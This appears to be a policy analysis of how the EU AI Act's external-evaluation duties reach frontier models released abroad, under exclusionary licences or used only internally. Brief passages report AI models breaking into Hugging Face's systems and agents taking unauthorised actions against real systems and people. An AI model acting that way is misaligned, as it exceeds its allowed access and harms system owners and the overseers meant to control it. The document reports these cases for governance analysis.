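Supplying a model free of charge also counts as placing it on the market if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include providing it through an API, a cloud service, a download from a public repository, a copy on a customer's own computers, a chatbot on a website or a phone app. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a single company in the EU seems to be enough. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they launch a model there.

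A model can also reach the EU through another company's product, so not launching it there is not enough to stay outside the Act. Suppose the Californian company sells access to its model only in North America, and a travel agency in Montreal offers customers in Germany a booking assistant built on it. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market, and the Californian company is its provider, the Act's term for whoever bears the duties.

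The company can avoid this outcome if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover products that customers intend for the EU. If the travel agency goes ahead anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

This transfers the duties to a company that can hardly fulfil them. The agency reaches the model through an API, so it can't give evaluators a version without refusal training or access to its internal workings. It has probably never signed the Code either, which leaves only Article 55, and that article doesn't mention outside evaluators. The rule may work well as a deterrent, because few businesses would want to be responsible for a frontier model they neither trained nor control, but it is a poor way to get the model tested.

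The table applies these rules to a developer that has signed the Code.

| Release | Do EU duties apply to the developer? | External evaluation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, including the EU | Yes | A full one before release, unless an exemption applies |
| Elsewhere first, the EU later | Yes, for the EU launch, or earlier if a customer's product brings the model in | A full one, but perhaps after people elsewhere have started using the model |
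| Never in the EU | No, if the developer clearly excludes EU use | None on account of the EU |
| Open weights, with a licence that excludes EU users | No, if the exclusion also covers other companies' products | None on account of the EU before release; anyone can test afterwards |
| Only inside the company | Disputed | None that the EU has so far enforced |

### Worldwide and staggered releases

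When a developer releases a model in the EU and the rest of the world at the same time, external evaluators finish testing it before it launches in any country. A customer in Lagos then gets an externally tested model, although no Nigerian law required the testing.

Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Because companies reserve computing power well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total used in training before the main training run begins. This also applies to models that a company intends to sell in the United States first and in Europe later, so the Commission's AI Office should already know about such a model when it launches in the United States.

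If a company launches a model elsewhere before launching it in the EU, the AI Office could try to argue that four weeks of external testing are due before the first launch anywhere, but the Commission's guidelines would give this argument weak support. The Commission says that assessing systemic risk may involve more thorough checks "before key decisions" in the model's life, and a launch to 100 million Americans looks like a key decision. But the guidelines leave the form and timing of these checks open.

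The rule on customers' products makes a staggered release less convenient. If the Californian company opens its API to American businesses in March without mentioning Europe, one of them could put the model into a service for European users that same week, and the EU duties would then apply earlier. The company must therefore clearly ban EU use until its EU release, and its multinational customers must keep the model out of their European products until then. Some customers will find this a nuisance, which reduces what the company gains by releasing elsewhere first.

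Companies have launched AI products late in Europe before, but the known disputes behind these delays concerned data protection. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish data protection authority said it hadn't received the information it needed. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch. It had postponed the European launch in 2024, after the Irish authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Both delays began before the duties on general-purpose models applied. They show that a large developer can stagger a launch for months, but they aren't evidence of how it would respond to external evaluation.

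### Models kept out of Europe

If a developer never offers a model in the EU and clearly excludes its use there, the Code sets no deadline for an external evaluation. Any external testing depends on the developer's policy, its agreements with governments, and US state laws. Those laws mostly require the developer to publish information rather than have outsiders test the model.

A release to a few selected customers is harder to classify. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, to vetted partners. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) says the company did this because the model could be misused and defenders needed time to adapt. These reasons apply in any country, so the restriction shouldn't count as an attempt to avoid EU law.

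CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, names three early recipients, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, all of them American. It objects that a head start for defenders helps only those who get it, and that this one went to companies already large enough to be included. A hospital or power company in the EU would have had to rely on whatever fixes the large companies passed on.

All three companies also have staff in Europe. If one of their European teams used the model under a commercial agreement, Anthropic would arguably have placed it on the EU market, because the definition has no exception for small or selective releases. If only teams in the United States used it, on American systems, the Act would probably not apply. A developer planning a similar release would have to account for this difference in its contracts.

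Keeping a model out of the EU protects people there only temporarily. CEPS estimates that open-source models match a new frontier ability after about six months. People in the EU could then download a model with similar abilities from another developer, who may never have had outsiders test it.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

Meta has used licences to withhold some models from the EU. With the licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta withheld the image-processing models from people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but let them use the text-only models. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same clause, which covered the whole family because all Llama 4 models process images.

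Meta had already said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The first draft of the Code came four months later, so the expectation of external evaluation cannot explain that decision.

Meta's clause made an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so an American company could build an app on Llama 4 and sell it to people in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, which came out after both releases, an exclusion must also cover such products to keep the developer outside the Act. A developer that copied Meta's clause today would probably still become the provider once someone else's app reached the EU.

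A stricter licence would put European start-ups in an awkward position. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't normally become its provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently do. But if the developer has excluded the EU and a start-up builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the start-up breaks the licence and becomes the provider, however little it changed the model. The start-up could still get the model tested more easily than the travel agency could, because it has the parameters and can let evaluators retrain the model or look inside it.

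Publishing a model's parameters doesn't exempt the developer from these duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they have systemic risk. A licence that excluded Europeans would probably not count as open source, because the Commission expects open-source models to be available to anyone interested, without unfair discrimination by country of origin.

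A licence also has no effect on someone who intends to break the law, and the developer can't take the files back if outside evaluators later find something alarming.

### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use their best models themselves long before they sell them, and some models never go on sale. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

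Whether the AI Act covers such models became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that existed only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites this finding and argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

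Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, takes the opposite view in an article that PYMNTS summarised that September. He reads the Act as generally excluding internal research models and tests done before a model goes on the market, and warns that the EU's rules may therefore not cover incidents in test environments.

Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, argues in detail that the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves in the EU. A model has to be part of such a system to be of much use. One that automates research, for example, needs computers, code and tools. Under recital 97, which the Commission repeats in its guidelines, a developer has placed its model on the market once it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the duties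 start when the developer's staff begin using the model, which may be months before any customer does.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then apply to a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but not to internal use of its most capable models.

The Act's text also gives Huijts some support. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company running experiments in a closed environment could rely on both passages.

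A separate article exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, and compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps the company use its chips more efficiently. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the particle collider at CERN is pure science on an enormous scale and the GDPR counts technological development as scientific research.

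Andrš and Huijts may disagree less than it seems, because she writes that such models "may" be covered and he writes that they "generally" aren't. The difficult cases are models that staff use every day for ordinary work. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include a company using it internally for work it must do to supply its customers. A model that writes and maintains the code of a chatbot sold in Europe fits this example fairly well. Huijts is probably right about most research models while they are used only for experiments, since they don't fit the example.

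AI models don't always stay confined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The Commission plans to apply the rules once an escaped model affects the EU market. This lets it investigate an incident afterwards, but doesn't require the model to be externally evaluated beforehand.

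Pistillo's main argument depends on the company using the system in the EU. It applies if engineers in Dublin use the model, but it is weaker if the company restricts the model to offices in California. In that case, Pistillo relies on another provision, which covers systems whose output people use in the EU, such as a model-generated report that the Californian office sends to colleagues in Paris. A company determined to avoid the duties could presumably keep both the model and its output away from its European staff.

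If a court accepted Pistillo's reading, a signatory would have to complete the external evaluation before its European staff began to use a new model for real work. The outside tests of GPT-5 would have missed that deadline. A developer also could not postpone the evaluation by launching in the United States first, because it would be due before either launch. People everywhere would then get an evaluated model because the company wanted to use it in its European offices.

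### What a developer loses by skipping the process

Appendix 2 of the Code gives developers a modest reason to put even models they release outside the EU through the EU's process. To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a developer needs a safe reference model. A model released after the Code's publication in July 2025 qualifies as one only if it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The developer must also know the model well, which is presumed under the Code if the developer built it, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

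Suppose the Californian company releases a new flagship model in Asia and the Americas in January, without an external evaluation or a Model Report. In June it wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version in Europe. If the flagship had been evaluated and had a Model Report, the company could have shown that the small model was no more dangerous and probably skipped a new evaluation. Instead, it has to compare the small model with the last model that had both, which may be a year old. If the small model scores clearly higher on the benchmarks, the company can't rely on that comparison and has to bring in outside evaluators.

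If the company releases only one later model, it loses little, since it pays for one evaluation either way. It loses more if it releases five variants that could all have used the flagship as their reference. The company can still put the flagship through the process if it later decides to sell it in Europe. Because the Code links the Model Report to the EU launch, it is less clear whether the company could send the AI Office a report for a model it will never place on the EU market, just so that model can serve as a reference.

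Appendix 2 therefore matters most to developers that sell many related models in Europe. It has no effect on a company that has given up on the EU market, and little effect on one whose next European release will be another flagship, because a flagship would rarely qualify for the exemption.

### Few other governments require evaluations

A government can have outsiders test the models sold to its citizens without waiting for the EU, but very few have acted. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules, as of the end of July 2026, of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or regulators. Outside the EU, they found no binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models, let alone to have outsiders do so.

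Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects the researchers examined, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in documents such as strategies and guidance. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on companies that buy, use or distribute AI. The prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, so the authorities have to wait until somebody causes harm. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions have the power to act on their results.

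The survey is a working paper that leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. It also includes draft laws, some of which are more ambitious. Schwab and colleagues count proposals in Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding in their sample for AI suppliers, and note that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries.

An earlier review by Bologa, published by CEPA, supports this. She found only two countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and both efforts had stalled. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it adopts much of the EU's single-market law anyway, so this is closer to extending EU law than to imitating it.

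A country can borrow from the Act and leave out much of it, as South Korea did. Its law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but only requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review with a ministry. Outside certification is optional, and CEPA gives the maximum fine as 30 million won (about €21,000), which a frontier developer could pay from a few minutes' revenue.

Researchers disagree about whether these countries should try to regulate developers at all. Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks they have little hope of constraining frontier companies abroad and would do better to regulate how people use AI at home. Schwab and colleagues think that countries can close some of the gaps in their own law without waiting for an international agreement. They also cite Iradukunda, who argued in 2025 that the Code will become the worldwide baseline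 for signatories because its measures concern the model itself and would be expensive to vary by market. If that's right, other countries can benefit without passing a law. But developers can easily vary the release date and many safeguards by market, so a government would be unwise to count on this.

### What people in other countries gain

Suppose the evaluators hired for a European launch discover that a model helps users find weaknesses in the software that runs water treatment plants. If the company retrains the model and sells the new version everywhere, a town in Peru is safer, although nobody in Peru paid for the test. If the evaluators publish their findings, the town's engineers can also learn which weaknesses to repair.

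Neither benefit is certain. The company may respond with a filter that it turns on only for European accounts, which would not help Peru. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office in the Model Report, which foreign governments have no right to see. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A country without such an agreement must rely on what the company and the evaluators publish.

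Governments can also learn from one another's tests. Christoph points to an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. He thinks incident reports would also be useful abroad, provided that countries' reporting systems are compatible, because they show what the evaluations missed.

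American policy could limit this exchange. The Trump administration has drawn up an unpublished framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or Japanese institute might no longer be able to test an American model before release, and other countries would depend even more on tests done for the United States or the EU.

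Even a thorough evaluation for the EU may miss the risks that matter most in other countries. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, so neither the developer nor the AI Office has to ask whether a model could inflame an ethnic conflict in Ethiopia or help criminals defraud users of mobile payments in Kenya. Evaluators may also never test the model in Amharic or Swahili, where its safeguards could be weaker than in English. To find such problems, a country needs evaluators who know its languages and the threats it faces, and a developer willing to give them access.
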